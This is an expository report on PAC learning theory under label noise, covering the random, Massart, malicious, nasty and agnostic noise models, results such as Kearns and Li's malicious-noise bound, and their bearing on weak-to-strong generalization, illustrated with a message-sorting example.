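# Learning from a Faulty Labeler: What PAC Results on Random, Massart, Malicious and Nasty Noise Say About Beating It

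## Learning from an imperfect labeler: the setting and the noise models

In supervised learning, a computer program learns a rule from labeled examples, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog". The simplest mathematical theory assumes that every label is correct. The theory of learning with noise describes how accurate a rule the program can still find when some of its examples are wrong. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since 1985. Their results differ by the kind of error, because a program can recover from some kinds far more easily than from others.

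Suppose a company wants to separate complaints from its other incoming messages. An employee labels a few thousand messages, getting 20 percent of them wrong, and a program trains only on those labels. In this report, the employee is the labeler, the program is the student, and the correct sorting rule is the target. Can the student mislabel fewer than 20 percent of new messages?

Although everything the student knows about complaints came from the labeler, whether it can outperform her depends largely on why she makes mistakes. She may understand complaints perfectly but hit the wrong key on one message in five. Those errors follow no pattern, so a student looking for a pattern has some hope of ignoring them. Or she may type flawlessly but never recognize sarcasm, and sarcastic complaints may make up 20 percent of the mail. The student can then learn her pattern of errors like any other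 pattern, and the labels contain no sign that it is a mistake.

AI safety researchers study the same question under the name weak-to-strong generalization. They take a strong pretrained model, one already trained on a large body of general data, and fine-tune it (train it further) on labels from a weaker model. They look for cases where the strong model, the student, trains only on these labels and still predicts better than the weaker model, its supervisor, an effect described in Li and Cai's *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026). In an experiment from Anthropic's 2026 project *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. The student might just imitate its supervisor, mistakes included, because it is trained to match the supervisor's labels. Researchers hope that pretraining has already made it capable enough at the task for rough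 labels to bring that ability out.

The weak model in these experiments stands in for people. Human supervisors can correct an AI system on work they understand, but AI systems are now given some work that no one person can check. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2026) gives the example of a cardiologist who can say only that a patient's disease is not cardiovascular. If training on flawed human labels reliably produced systems that make fewer errors than the humans, people could supervise work beyond their own knowledge. Anthropic expects that a general method for this would let automated research extend to problems whose outcomes nobody can grade directly. If the systems instead learned the humans' errors, the humans would have trouble noticing.

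### PAC learning

Most of the theory uses a definition of learning that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984: probably approximately correct learning, or PAC learning. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, surveys what has come of it. Inputs come from a set X, here the set of all possible messages, and an unknown probability distribution D determines how often each one turns up. The target f assigns every input its correct label, 0 or 1. It belongs to a concept class C, a set of candidate rules that the student knows in advance. The student receives m examples, each consisting of an input drawn independently from D and its label, and outputs a hypothesis h, which is its own rule for labeling inputs. The hypothesis is good enough if

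Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε, for x drawn from D,

and a PAC learning algorithm must produce a good enough hypothesis with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the target in C and whatever the distribution D.

Servedio explains that the definition needs the accuracy parameter ε to allow for rare inputs that the sample may never contain, and the confidence parameter δ to allow for the chance that the whole sample is unrepresentative. The training and test inputs come from the same D because experience helps only in a similar environment. An animal that has learned which savannah plants to eat may be no better off in a rain forest. Some results concern an easier version, fixed-distribution learning, in which the student has to handle only one particular D.

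The concept class C limits which rules the target could be. If C contained every possible rule, a learner could infer nothing from the labels in the sample about any other message. Suppose the company describes each message by 20 yes-or-no features (mentions a refund, contains an order number, says thank you), and the target is a conjunction, a rule that calls a message a complaint when certain features are present and others are absent. A conjunction can require, forbid or ignore each feature, so C, the class of all such conjunctions, has 3^20 members, about 3.5 billion.

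With correct labels, a few hundred examples are enough to search this class. A bad rule, one with error above ε, agrees with a single random example with probability below 1 − ε. It agrees with all of m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). So the chance that some bad rule among the |C| candidates fits the whole sample is at most |C| · e^(−εm), and this falls to δ once

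m ≥ (1/ε) · (ln |C| + ln(1/δ)).

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 that comes to 532 messages.

Many useful classes are infinite, and there the count |C| is no help. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, replaces it. A class shatters a set of inputs if its rules can label that set in every possible way, which for k inputs means all 2^k ways. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters:

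d = max { |S| : the rules in C produce all 2^|S| labelings of S }.

The rules "complaint if the message has at least t exclamation marks", one for each number t, form an infinite class. We can give any single message either label by choosing t, but we can't give any two messages all four combinations of labels. For example, if one message has two exclamation marks and another has five, no t makes the first a complaint and the second not. So d = 1. For rules that compare a weighted sum of n numerical features with a threshold, Servedio gives d = n + 1. In bounds on the sample size, d replaces ln |C|, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

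Wrong labels cause trouble even for very simple students. When the labels are correct, a student can easily find a conjunction that fits the sample. It starts with the rule that both requires and forbids every feature, then removes each condition that some complaint in the sample violates. But if the labeler marks even one thank-you note as a complaint, the student may remove conditions that belong to the target, and it never restores them.

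In a noisy sample there may be no rule in C that fits every label anyway. The student can then look for the one that fits best. This is empirical risk minimization, or ERM: choose the concept c in C that minimizes

(1/m) · Σ 1{c(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ},

where yᵢ is the label supplied for the input xᵢ, the sum runs over the m examples, and 1{·} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. ERM is easy to state, but carrying it out can take an impractical amount of computation. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, works through conjunctions that only require features, and forbid none, as a hard case. Theorists therefore keep two questions apart, how many examples a student needs and how long it must compute. Some, like Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, measure the second by counting calls to an ERM oracle, an imaginary subroutine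 that returns the best-fitting concept on request.

### True error and label disagreement

Once labels can be wrong, a hypothesis has two error rates. Its true error is the probability that it differs from the target on a fresh input, and its label disagreement is the probability that it differs from the label supplied:

err(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)]

disagreement(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y]

The company cares how often the student's answers are wrong, but the student can measure only how often they disagree with the labeler, by checking them against labels it did not train on. Papers use different terms for these two measures. Diochnos calls them "risk" and "disagreement rate", while *Boosting in the Presence of Massart Noise* (2021) uses "function error" and "misclassification error". Blanc notes that both measures are common in the agnostic noise model, so a reader has to check which one a theorem is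 about.

When the labeler's mistakes are independent coin tosses, a simple identity connects the two. Suppose she gives input x the wrong label with probability η(x), tossing a new coin each time. Fix an x. If the student is right about it, the student disagrees with the label exactly when the label is wrong, which has probability η(x). If the student is wrong, then, because there are only two labels, it disagrees exactly when the label is right, which has probability 1 − η(x). The second probability exceeds the first by 1 − 2η(x). Averaging over inputs from D gives

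disagreement(h) = E[η(x)] + E[(1 − 2η(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ f(x)}].

*Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (2020) includes a proof of this relation for the sake of completeness and calls the fact it rests on well known. The first term is the disagreement of the target itself, which many papers write as OPT. If the error rate is the same number η for every input, the identity shrinks to the form that Diochnos credits to Dana Angluin and Philip Laird:

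disagreement(h) = η + (1 − 2η) · err(h).

For the employee who hits the wrong key on one message in five, the disagreement rate is 0.2 + 0.6 · err(h). A student that makes no errors disagrees with her on 20 percent of messages. A student that errs on 5 percent disagrees with her on 23 percent, including 19 percent where the student is right and the label is wrong. If a second employee with the same error rate independently labels the same mail, the two employees disagree on 32 percent of it (0.2 + 0.6 · 0.2). So any student that disagrees with the first employee on less than 32 percent of fresh messages is more accurate than she is.

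The disagreement has to be measured on fresh messages. The student has already seen the noisy labels on the training messages, and if it is flexible enough to memorize them, it can bring its disagreement there down to zero whatever its true error is.

The calculation also relies on the labeler's mistakes being coin tosses. For the employee who misses sarcasm, η(x) is 1 on sarcastic complaints and 0 on everything else. The identity still holds, but the factor 1 − 2η(x) is now −1 on the sarcastic messages, so each one the student gets right adds to its disagreement with her. A perfect student disagrees with her on 20 percent of the mail, while a perfect copy of her has no disagreement and a true error of 20 percent, so minimizing disagreement pushes the student toward copying her. The disagreement rate also no longer determines the true error. With coin tosses, a disagreement rate of 23 percent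 implies a true error of 5 percent. Here the true error could be 3 percent, if the student corrected all her mistakes and added 3 points of its own, or 43 percent, if it kept all her mistakes and added 23 points.

Beating the labeler means having a lower true error than the labeler. If she is a fixed function w from inputs to labels, the condition is err(h) < err(w). If she errs at random, her true error is E[η(x)], so the condition is err(h) < E[η(x)]. This is a modest standard, since a student with 19 percent error beats a labeler with 20 percent, even though the same student might have reached 1 percent with correct labels. Li and Cai study students that learn from several supervisors at once and predict numbers rather than categories. They distinguish three standards: doing better than the combined labels the student trained on, doing better than the best single supervisor, and doing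 as well as a student with correct labels. They show that none of these implies another.

### Six models of error

A noise model is a precise assumption about how wrong examples get into the sample. The mildest is random classification noise, which Angluin and Laird proposed in 1988. Each example's label flips independently with the same probability η, which is below 1/2. At η = 1/2, the labels would be fair coin tosses and carry no information about the target.

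Massart noise lets the rate vary with the input, as it would for a labeler who finds some messages harder than others, but η(x) must never exceed a bound η that is below 1/2. If the employee is wrong 5 percent of the time on the easy half of the mail and 35 percent of the time on the hard half, her overall error is still 20 percent, but the noise rate η in a theorem about Massart noise would be at least 0.35. A student whose error is below η has therefore not necessarily beaten the labeler. The identity also shows that a student's error on easy mail has weight 0.9 in its disagreement with the labeler, while an error on hard mail has weight only 0.3. Diochnos describes related models such as class-conditional noise, where the rate depends on the correct label, and Tsybakov noise, where the rate may come arbitrarily close to 1/2 as long as few inputs have such rates.

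The other four models involve an adversary. This avoids any assumption about the pattern of the errors, so a guarantee covers the worst possible pattern. It doesn't imply that the labeler is trying to sabotage the student.

Under malicious noise, which Valiant introduced in 1985, an adversary can replace each example, independently with probability η, with any input and any label. Otherwise, the student gets a correct example. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, in which the adversary knows the examples so far but not the ones to come.

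Nader Bshouty, Nadav Eiron and Eyal Kushilevitz introduced nasty noise in 2002. The adversary sees the entire correct sample of n examples, then chooses which ones to replace and what to replace them with. The number of replacements must follow the distribution Bin(n, η), as if a biased coin had been flipped for each example, so it averages ηn. Blanc and colleagues explain that, roughly speaking, a malicious adversary can only add bad examples, while a nasty one can also remove good ones. If 2 percent of the company's messages report a dangerous defect, malicious noise at a rate of 20 percent leaves about four-fifths of those reports in the sample. A nasty adversary at the same rate can replace all of them and still have most of its replacements left.

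Nasty classification noise is the same model, except that the adversary can change only the labels. Under agnostic noise, the adversary must also commit to a labeling function before any sample is drawn. The function may be randomized, and it must differ from the target with probability at most η. The student then receives ordinary random inputs labeled by that function. Servedio describes agnostic learning more generally, with an arbitrary distribution over input-label pairs and no assumption that a target exists. The student's task is then to predict the labels almost as well as the best concept in C.

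| Noise model | Who picks the corrupted examples | What can change | Is the corruption drawn afresh each time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification | Chance, at the same rate η for every input | Label only | Yes, even when the same input recurs |
| Massart | Chance, at a rate η(x) that depends on the input | Label only | Yes, at that input's own rate |
| Malicious | Chance, at rate η; an adversary then picks the replacement | Input and label | The coin toss is; the replacement need not be |
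| Nasty | An adversary who has seen the whole correct sample | Input and label | No |
| Nasty classification | An adversary who has seen the whole correct sample | Label only | No |
| Agnostic | An adversary, by fixing a labeling function in advance | Label only | Only if the function is randomized; otherwise it repeats its errors |

The last column matters most when inputs repeat. Suppose the company shows the same message to the labeler a hundred times. If her only errors come from hitting the wrong key, about 80 of the labels will be right. If the message is sarcastic and she doesn't see it, all hundred will be wrong, and asking her again won't help.

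The models overlap. Random noise is Massart noise with a constant rate, and both are agnostic noise with a randomized labeling function, at a rate equal to the average of η(x). The employee who misses sarcasm is an agnostic labeler with rate 0.2, and so is any fixed program that mislabels 20 percent of inputs, whatever those inputs have in common. Calling a labeler agnostic describes only how often she is wrong. The comparison between student and labeler is less precise under malicious and nasty noise, because the adversary can invent inputs and there may be no labeling function w whose true error one could compute. The usual benchmark there is the noise rate η, the share of the sample that the adversary controls.

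## Malicious errors, 1985 to 1993: the first limit on learning from corrupted examples

Valiant (1985) introduced the first noise model in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, a paper mainly about which rules of the form "this combination of features, or that one, or that one" a program can learn in a reasonable amount of time. He also extended his algorithms so that they provably tolerated a low rate of errors of any kind in the examples, and he raised the possibility that "the learning phenomenon is only feasible with very low error rates".

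Conjunctions show why. A student that learns a conjunction by removing conditions can tolerate some errors if it removes a condition only when more than a small share of the complaints violate it. With n features there are 2n conditions, so a student willing to reject a share ε/2 of the complaints in its sample can let a share of about ε/(4n) violate each condition. An adversary that controls more of the sample than that can submit fake complaints that all violate one correct condition, and the student will remove it. For the company's 20 features and ε = 0.05, more than one fake per 1,600 complaints is enough. Valiant's algorithm for conjunctions tolerates a noise rate on the order of ε/n.

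That could have been a weakness of the algorithm. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (presented in 1988, published in full in 1993), Kearns and Li asked how much error the best possible algorithm could tolerate. They kept the errors malicious because PAC learning assumes nothing about how the inputs are distributed, so it would be odd to assume that the errors are well behaved. They also doubted that real errors are well behaved, since a hardware fault may be rare and still corrupt the data unpredictably. Their adversary knows the target, the distribution and the current state of the student's computation, and has unlimited computing power.

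Their first theorem puts a ceiling on the noise. A student can guarantee a true error below ε only if

η < ε/(1 + ε).

Solving for ε shows that, at noise rate η, no student that outputs a deterministic hypothesis can guarantee a true error below η/(1 − η).

### The method of induced distributions

The student receives only a mixture of correctly labeled inputs from the distribution D and whatever the adversary submits. Kearns and Li call this mixture the induced distribution. Their method is to construct two or more situations, each with its own target and adversary, that produce exactly the same mixture, even though a hypothesis that is good in one situation is bad in another. The student then cannot tell from the sample which situation it is in and can only guess.

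In their original proof, the student can ask for a positive or a negative example, as was common at the time. The two possible targets label two rare inputs differently, and the adversary presents each of these inputs as an example of the wrong kind. Diochnos restates the theorem with a single distribution and a single input to tamper with, which makes the proof short enough to give in full.

Take two concepts c₁ and c₂ that give the same label to an input u and different labels to an input v. Let D produce v with probability ε and u with probability 1 − ε. This makes v a heavy point, a single input with so much probability that it keeps recurring in the sample. Whenever the adversary gets to replace an example, it submits v with the wrong label. The student then receives examples with these probabilities:

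| Example | If the target is c₁ | If the target is c₂ |
|---|---|---|
| u, with its correct label | (1 − η)(1 − ε) | (1 − η)(1 − ε) |
| v, with the label c₁ gives it | (1 − η)ε | η |
| v, with the label c₂ gives it | η | (1 − η)ε |

The two columns are identical when η = (1 − η)ε, or η = ε/(1 + ε). At that noise rate the samples have the same distribution whether the target is c₁ or c₂, so the student's hypothesis labels v the way c₁ does with the same probability p in both cases. The student gets v wrong with probability 1 − p if the target is c₁ and with probability p if it is c₂. One of these is at least 1/2, and getting v wrong means a true error of at least ε. The student therefore fails at least half the time for one of the two targets, whereas a PAC learner must be able to make its chance of failure arbitrarily small. If the noise rate is higher than ε/(1 + ε), the adversary can bring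 it down to that value by sometimes submitting an honest example.

Suppose η = 0.2 in the company's sample. The formula gives ε = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so let a quarter of the mail be identical messages that customers send by pressing a button on the website. The button message mentions a refund and says thank you, and no other message mentions a refund. One candidate rule labels a message a complaint if it mentions a refund. The other also requires that the message not say thank you. The two rules disagree only about the button message.

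Out of 1,000 training examples, about 800 are honest, and 200 of those are button messages. The adversary's 200 examples are all button messages too, with the wrong label. The button message therefore makes up 40 percent of the training data, compared with 25 percent of the real mail. Whichever rule is true, 200 of its 400 copies are labeled "complaint" and 200 are labeled "not a complaint".

Even if the student knows the two candidate rules, the noise rate and the exact make-up of the real mail, it can work out only that 200 of the button messages are fakes, not which 200. A million examples would show the same even split more precisely, and extra computing time wouldn't help because there is nothing left to compute. *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues, 1999) describes it as well known that the limit applies regardless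 of sample size. If the student guesses wrong, it mislabels a quarter of future mail, although the adversary corrupted only a fifth of the sample.

So a student facing malicious errors can't guarantee an error rate as low as the noise rate, let alone lower. At low rates the difference is negligible (1 percent noise gives an error floor of 1.01 percent), but it grows, and at a noise rate of one third the floor reaches 50 percent. The single-distribution version of the theorem applies to any concept class containing two rules that agree on one input and disagree on another, and it's hard to think of a useful class without such a pair. The bound assumes the student must cope with every distribution. On a particular distribution, especially one where no single input has high probability, a student may do better.

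The limit also depends on the student committing to one answer for the button message. For hypotheses that toss coins, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues replaced it with 2ε/(1 + 2ε), which makes the error floor half as high. Servedio gives the result in this form. Kearns and Li had remarked that all their results carry over to such hypotheses, but they were wrong about this theorem.

### What a student can still guarantee

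Among deterministic hypotheses the floor is also the best achievable error, and ERM achieves it. The argument takes a few lines if the sample is large enough for shares of the sample to match probabilities. The target disagrees only with examples the adversary submitted, so its disagreement with the sample is at most η. A hypothesis h is wrong on a share err(h) of the honest examples, and these make up 1 − η of the sample, so h disagrees with at least (1 − η) · err(h) of it, even if every one of the adversary's examples agrees with h. ERM picks a hypothesis that disagrees no more than the target does. Therefore

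(1 − η) · err(h) ≤ η, and so err(h) ≤ η/(1 − η).

At η = 0.2, ERM has a true error of at most about 25 percent, and no student that outputs a deterministic hypothesis can guarantee a lower error.

Kearns and Li proved a rougher version that comes with an explicit sample size. If η is below ε/4, a hypothesis with true error ε or more agrees with a random example with probability at most (1 − η)(1 − ε) + η, which is below 1 − 3ε/4. It should therefore disagree with more than 3ε/4 of the sample, while the target should disagree with less than ε/4. Any hypothesis that disagrees with at most ε/2 of a large enough sample is then good with high probability, and the target itself will normally pass the test, so the student can expect to find one. The required number of examples is

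m ≥ (24/ε) · (ln |C| + ln(2/δ)).

For the company's 3.5 billion conjunctions, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that comes to about 13,000 complaints and as many other messages, compared with 532 messages in all when every label is correct. The tolerated noise rate is 1.25 percent. The proof uses generous constants, so a real student would probably manage with fewer examples, but the number needed does rise steeply near the limit. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that if the noise rate is Δ below ε/(1 + ε), any student needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, up to logarithmic factors. Halving Δ roughly quadruples the first term. ERM reaches the best possible error but needs about dε/Δ² examples, which is not the fewest possible.

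Kearns and Li also dropped the assumption that errors arrive independently. The number of disagreements a student counts doesn't depend on when the errors arrived, so their approach covers bursts, in which a faulty transmission line ruins every example for a short time.

Computation is the harder problem. For a few classes, an efficient algorithm tolerates a noise rate proportional to ε, which is optimal up to a constant factor. For example, suppose the correct rule depends only on how many of the 20 features a message has. The student sorts the sample by that number and labels each of the 21 groups by majority vote. All the correct labels within a group are the same, so either the majority or the minority consists entirely of errors. The student's disagreements with the sample therefore never outnumber the errors in it, so the previous theorem applies.

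Kearns and Li found evidence that nothing so simple will work for conjunctions. They connected the problem to set cover, where each set has a weight and the task is to choose sets of minimum total weight that together contain every element of a list. An efficient student that outputs conjunctions and tolerates a noise rate of ε/r would yield an efficient algorithm that finds covers weighing at most 2r times the minimum. The best method known at the time was greedy, and its covers can exceed the minimum weight by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of elements. A student that tolerated a fixed fraction of ε, however many features there were, would have kept that factor constant, a breakthrough on a much older problem.

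Kearns and Li did find a way to give any efficient learning algorithm some resistance to errors. Suppose the algorithm needs m correct examples. If the noise rate is far below 1/m, a sample of that size will probably contain no errors, and the algorithm can run unchanged. To handle more noise, they run it many times on fresh samples. At a noise rate of (ln m)/m, about one sample in m is free of errors. For m = 1,000, the rate is 0.7 percent and about one sample in 1,000 is clean. The student doesn't know which one, so it tests all the resulting hypotheses on further noisy examples and keeps the one with the fewest disagreements. This test tolerates noise up to about ε/8, even if a single error would ruin the original algorithm.

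The gain over doing nothing is only a factor of ln m, about 7 in this example. And since m has to grow at least in proportion to d/ε, the tolerated rate shrinks as the concept class gets richer, while the limit ε/(1 + ε) does not change. In a 2025 survey, Servedio still considers it quite challenging to improve on this general method for nontrivial classes without assumptions about the distribution. So for most classes, a student with unlimited time could tolerate much more noise than any known efficient student can.

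### Learning from positive examples alone

Some algorithms of the period used only positive examples. The algorithm that learns conjunctions by removing conditions, for instance, looks only at complaints and ignores all other mail. Kearns and Li showed that learning from positive examples alone tolerates far less malicious error than learning from both kinds, and that no algorithm restricted to positive examples can avoid this limit.

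Consider 20 candidate rules, each of which requires just one of the 20 features. Let v be a message with all 20 features, and for each j let uⱼ be a message with every feature except j. Every rule accepts v, and only rule j rejects uⱼ. Suppose rule 7 is the target. Most genuine complaints are copies of v, and the remaining share ε is spread evenly over the 19 incomplete messages other than u₇. Whenever the adversary gets a turn, it submits u₇ as a complaint. When η = (1 − η) · ε/19, all 20 incomplete messages turn up equally often, so the learner cannot tell from the complaints which one came from the adversary.

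The student can't reject all 20, because it would then miss a share ε of the real complaints. If it accepts number 7, the result may be even worse, because the company's other mail may consist entirely of copies of u₇, which the student would label as complaints. The safest policy is to accept one of the 20 at random, which picks the intruder one time in 20, so a student that has to be more reliable than that can't succeed.

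For conjunctions over n features, this gives a limit of η < ε/(n − 1). With n = 20 and ε = 0.05, the student can tolerate at most 0.26 percent noise, while the general limit for students that see both kinds of example is 4.8 percent. Valiant's algorithm tolerates noise of order ε/n, so it is within a constant factor of the best possible for a student using only positive examples. His suspicion about very low error rates was correct for that kind of student but too pessimistic for some others. In the example, the company's other mail would settle the question, because u₇ would appear throughout it.

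The adversary in this proof doesn't need to be malicious. If all the ordinary messages are copies of u₇ and a labeler occasionally marks one as a complaint by accident, u₇ still appears among the complaints. Kearns and Li point out that the bound therefore also applies to random label errors, even though a student that sees both kinds of example can tolerate such errors at rates close to 1/2.

### The role of inserted inputs

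The floor of η/(1 − η) comes from the adversary's power to choose inputs as well as labels. In the company's sample, the adversary placed all 200 of its errors on the button message, which raised that message from 25 percent of the mail to 40 percent of the data. If the adversary could change only the labels of the 200 examples that chance assigned to it, about 50 of them would be button messages. The sample would then contain about 250 button messages, 200 of them correctly labeled, and a majority vote would give the correct label. Diochnos treats this label-only version of malicious noise as a separate model.

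Kearns and Li made the same comparison with random label errors. A mislabeled example still comes from the natural distribution, while a malicious adversary can give the learner many inputs that never occur in reality. They found that this difference had a crucial effect on the tolerable error rate.

It also affects the design of efficient algorithms. *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (Klivans, Long and Servedio, 2009) studies rules that compare a weighted sum of numerical features with a threshold. A simple algorithm averages the positive examples and uses the result as its weights. An adversary that can insert inputs will place them so that they all pull the average the same way. To counter this, Klivans and colleagues find the direction in which the sample varies most. If the variation is suspiciously large, they discard the most extreme examples in that direction and repeat until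 no direction stands out. They omit this step when the adversary can change only labels. For a broad family of distributions that includes the spherical bell curve, their algorithm tolerates a malicious noise rate of order ε³/log²(n/ε), where n is the number of features. With label errors alone, the rate is of order ε³/log(1/ε), which doesn't shrink as features are added.

A supervisor that only labels inputs drawn by someone else can't add inputs of its own. The employee who misses sarcasm, for example, concentrates her errors on one kind of message but doesn't add any messages. The same is true of the weak model in a weak-to-strong experiment if the researchers choose the questions and the model only answers them. In such cases the 1988 argument gives no reason to expect a floor, though there may be other reasons.

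Supervisors who write demonstrations are in a different position, because they supply the question as well as the answer. So are supervisors who both select the training questions and answer them. The clearest case is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples in someone else's training data. Blanc and colleagues describe it as closely related to malicious noise. But the proof uses only the resulting data, which can arise without an attacker. If an employee writes a fifth of the training examples, all about the button message because customers send it so often, and she misunderstands that message, the student ends up with the same 200 labels on each side.

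## Random label errors, 1988 to 2005: how a student can reach near-zero error

Angluin and Laird (1988) proved in *Learning From Noisy Examples* that a student can bring its true error arbitrarily close to zero if the labeler can't choose the inputs and her mistakes don't depend on them. This holds even if the labeler is wrong 49 percent of the time, though the student then needs far more examples. Their illustration is a customs official who learns to recognize smugglers from luggage searches. A search sometimes misses contraband, or finds some that a stranger hid in an innocent traveler's bag.

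### Why the target fits the noisy labels best

At a constant noise rate η, a rule with true error ε disagrees with a fraction η + ε(1 − 2η) of the labels. When η is below 1/2, this fraction rises with ε, so the target, which has no true error, has the lowest disagreement of any rule, η. For the employee who hits the wrong key on one message in five, the target disagrees with 20 percent of the labels, and any rule with a true error of 5 percent or more disagrees with at least 23 percent. The student needs a sample large enough to tell 20 percent from 23 percent for every rule in the class at once.

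A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, says how large. The disagreement rate that a student measures on m random examples is off by t or more with probability at most 2e^(−2mt²). Let t be half the gap, ε(1 − 2η)/2. If every measurement is off by less than that, no bad rule can look better than the target, and ERM picks a good rule. Adding up the chances of failure over all |C| rules gives Angluin and Laird's bound, here in the form that Diochnos uses:

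m ≥ 2/(ε²(1 − 2η)²) · ln(2|C|/δ).

A student that knows only an upper limit on the noise rate can use that limit in place of η. For the company's 3.5 billion conjunctions, with ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and η = 0.2, the bound comes to about 60,600 messages, whereas 532 were enough with correct labels.

Most of that increase comes from the proof, since the formula asks for 21,800 messages even when η is zero. Laird soon found a better bound, which grows with 1/ε rather than 1/ε². To see why 1/ε is enough, compare a bad rule with the target only on the messages where the two differ. On all other messages they agree with the label together or disagree with it together, so those messages can't decide between them. Where they differ, the label supports the target with probability 1 − η. The bad rule can match the target's score only if at least half of those labels are wrong, and a Chernoff bound puts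 the probability of this at no more than (1 − ε(1 − 2√(η(1 − η))))^m. It is therefore enough to have

m ≥ ln(|C|/δ) / (ε · (1 − 2√(η(1 − η)))).

With η = 0, this is the bound for correct labels. With η = 0.2, the term in the outer brackets is 0.2, so the noise multiplies the number of messages by five.

| Noise rate η | Messages by Angluin and Laird's bound | Messages by the sharper bound |
|---|---|---|
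| 0 | 21,800 | 532 |
| 0.1 | 34,100 | 1,330 |
| 0.2 | 60,600 | 2,660 |
| 0.3 | 136,000 | 6,370 |
| 0.4 | 545,000 | 26,300 |
| 0.45 | 2.2 million | 106,000 |
| 0.49 | 55 million | 2.7 million |

If η = 1/2 − Δ and Δ is small, the term in brackets is about 2Δ², so halving the distance to 1/2 quadruples the number of messages, as happens when η rises from 0.4 to 0.45. For infinite classes, the VC dimension d replaces ln |C|, and the number of messages needed is of order d/(εΔ²), up to logarithmic factors. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a lower bound of the same order, so no student can do much better, even with a quantum computer that receives its examples in superposition.

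The employee's true error is 20 percent. By the sharper bound, 665 of her labels are enough to train a student more accurate than she is, with 99 percent confidence. With about 13,300 labels the student's error falls below 1 percent, and with 133,000 below 0.1 percent. She never has to label a message twice, because a single conjunction classifies thousands of different messages, and her correct labels on most of them outweigh her errors on the rest.

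The student can also estimate how often she is wrong, without any labels it knows to be correct. The best rule in the class disagrees with about a fraction η of the labels, so its disagreement rate is an estimate of η. How precise the estimate must be depends on how close η is to 1/2, which the student doesn't know in advance. Angluin and Laird's procedure therefore starts by guessing that η is at most 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16, halving the distance to 1/2 each time and drawing a larger sample for each guess. It stops when the lowest disagreement rate of any rule in the class is safely below the current guess. In the company's case, it would normally stop at 3/8, after about 4,600 messages. Diochnos shows that, when the procedure succeeds, the upper limit it returns is at least a quarter as far from 1/2 as the true rate is. Using this limit instead of the true rate therefore increases the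 number of labels needed by no more than a constant factor.

### The assumptions behind the result

The proof assumes that the labeler's mistakes are independent, that they occur at one constant rate, and that the target is in the class.

Angluin and Laird give a small example of how ERM can fail when the noise rate varies. Suppose the company receives only two different messages, a and b, and both are complaints. Message a makes up 10 percent of the mail, and the labeler gets it wrong 60 percent of the time. Message b makes up the other 90 percent, and she gets it wrong 48 percent of the time. The target disagrees with 49.2 percent of her labels, while a rule that calls only b a complaint disagrees with 47.2 percent. ERM therefore picks the wrong rule, even though the average noise rate is below 1/2, because she is wrong more often than right on message a. If the rate varied but stayed below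 1/2 on every message, as under Massart noise, each of the student's errors would still add to its disagreement with her labels, and the target would still fit best. ERM therefore doesn't need a constant rate, although the faster methods described below do.

The error rate may also vary over time. In *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, Kearns (1998) lets an adversary fix in advance how likely each successive label is to be wrong, as long as the average never exceeds η. An employee might mislabel 5 percent of messages in the morning and 35 percent in the afternoon, or a hundred in a row while she is distracted. Kearns shows that if a student can learn a class efficiently at a constant error rate, the student can also do so here by shuffling the examples first. Shuffling works only because the adversary chooses the rates before seeing the messages. If sarcastic complaints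 all arrived in the afternoon, when the error rate is higher, the errors would depend on the content. A fixed program labels mail without any randomness, so the theorem covers it only if its errors look random to the student.

Diochnos points out that the identity still holds if the target is outside the class. Ranking the rules by how often they disagree with the noisy labels still puts them in the right order. The student ends up close to the best rule available, but that rule may be worse than the labeler. Suppose complaints follow a complicated pattern and the best conjunction gets 25 percent of the mail wrong. With enough data, the student will be wrong about 25 percent of the time, against the employee's 20 percent. It will also overestimate her error rate as 35 percent, because the best conjunction disagrees with that share of her labels (0.2 + 0.6 · 0.25).

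### Learning from percentages

A computer can search the 3.5 billion conjunctions of 20 features, but with 100 features there are about 5 · 10^47, and a clever search is unlikely to help in general. Angluin and Laird showed this by translating vertex cover into ERM. Vertex cover asks for the smallest set of points in a network that includes at least one end of every link. In the translation, each point becomes a feature. The sample contains one complaint for each point, lacking only that point's feature, and many copies of a non-complaint for each link, lacking only the two features at the link's ends. Each feature the rule requires makes it wrongly reject one complaint, and the rule rejects a link's non-complaints only if it requires at least one of the link's two features. The conjunction with the fewest disagreements therefore requires exactly the features in a smallest vertex cover. Vertex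 cover is NP-complete, which means that no efficient algorithm is known for it and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

But the student needs only a rule with low true error, which doesn't have to be the one that fits the sample best. Angluin and Laird found an efficient way to get one by testing each condition separately. If the condition "mentions a refund" belongs to the target, no message that violates it is really a complaint, so the labeler calls 20 percent of those messages complaints by mistake. If "says thank you" isn't part of the target, and 30 percent of the messages without a thank-you are complaints, the labeler will call 38 percent of those messages complaints (0.2 + 0.6 · 0.3). The student drops the conditions whose percentage is clearly above the noise rate and keeps the others, so each decision rests on a large group of labels instead of a single violation.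 A condition that messages hardly ever violate can stay or go, since it makes little difference.

Kearns turned the idea into a general method, first presented in 1993. In his statistical query model, the student never sees individual examples. It asks for the percentage of correctly labeled examples that have some property, such as "the message is a complaint and doesn't say thank you". With each question it states a tolerance τ, and the answer can be off by up to τ. An efficient algorithm must use properties that are quick to check and tolerances that aren't extremely small. Kearns proved that any class a student can learn efficiently this way can also be learned efficiently from examples with random label noise, at any noise rate below 1/2.

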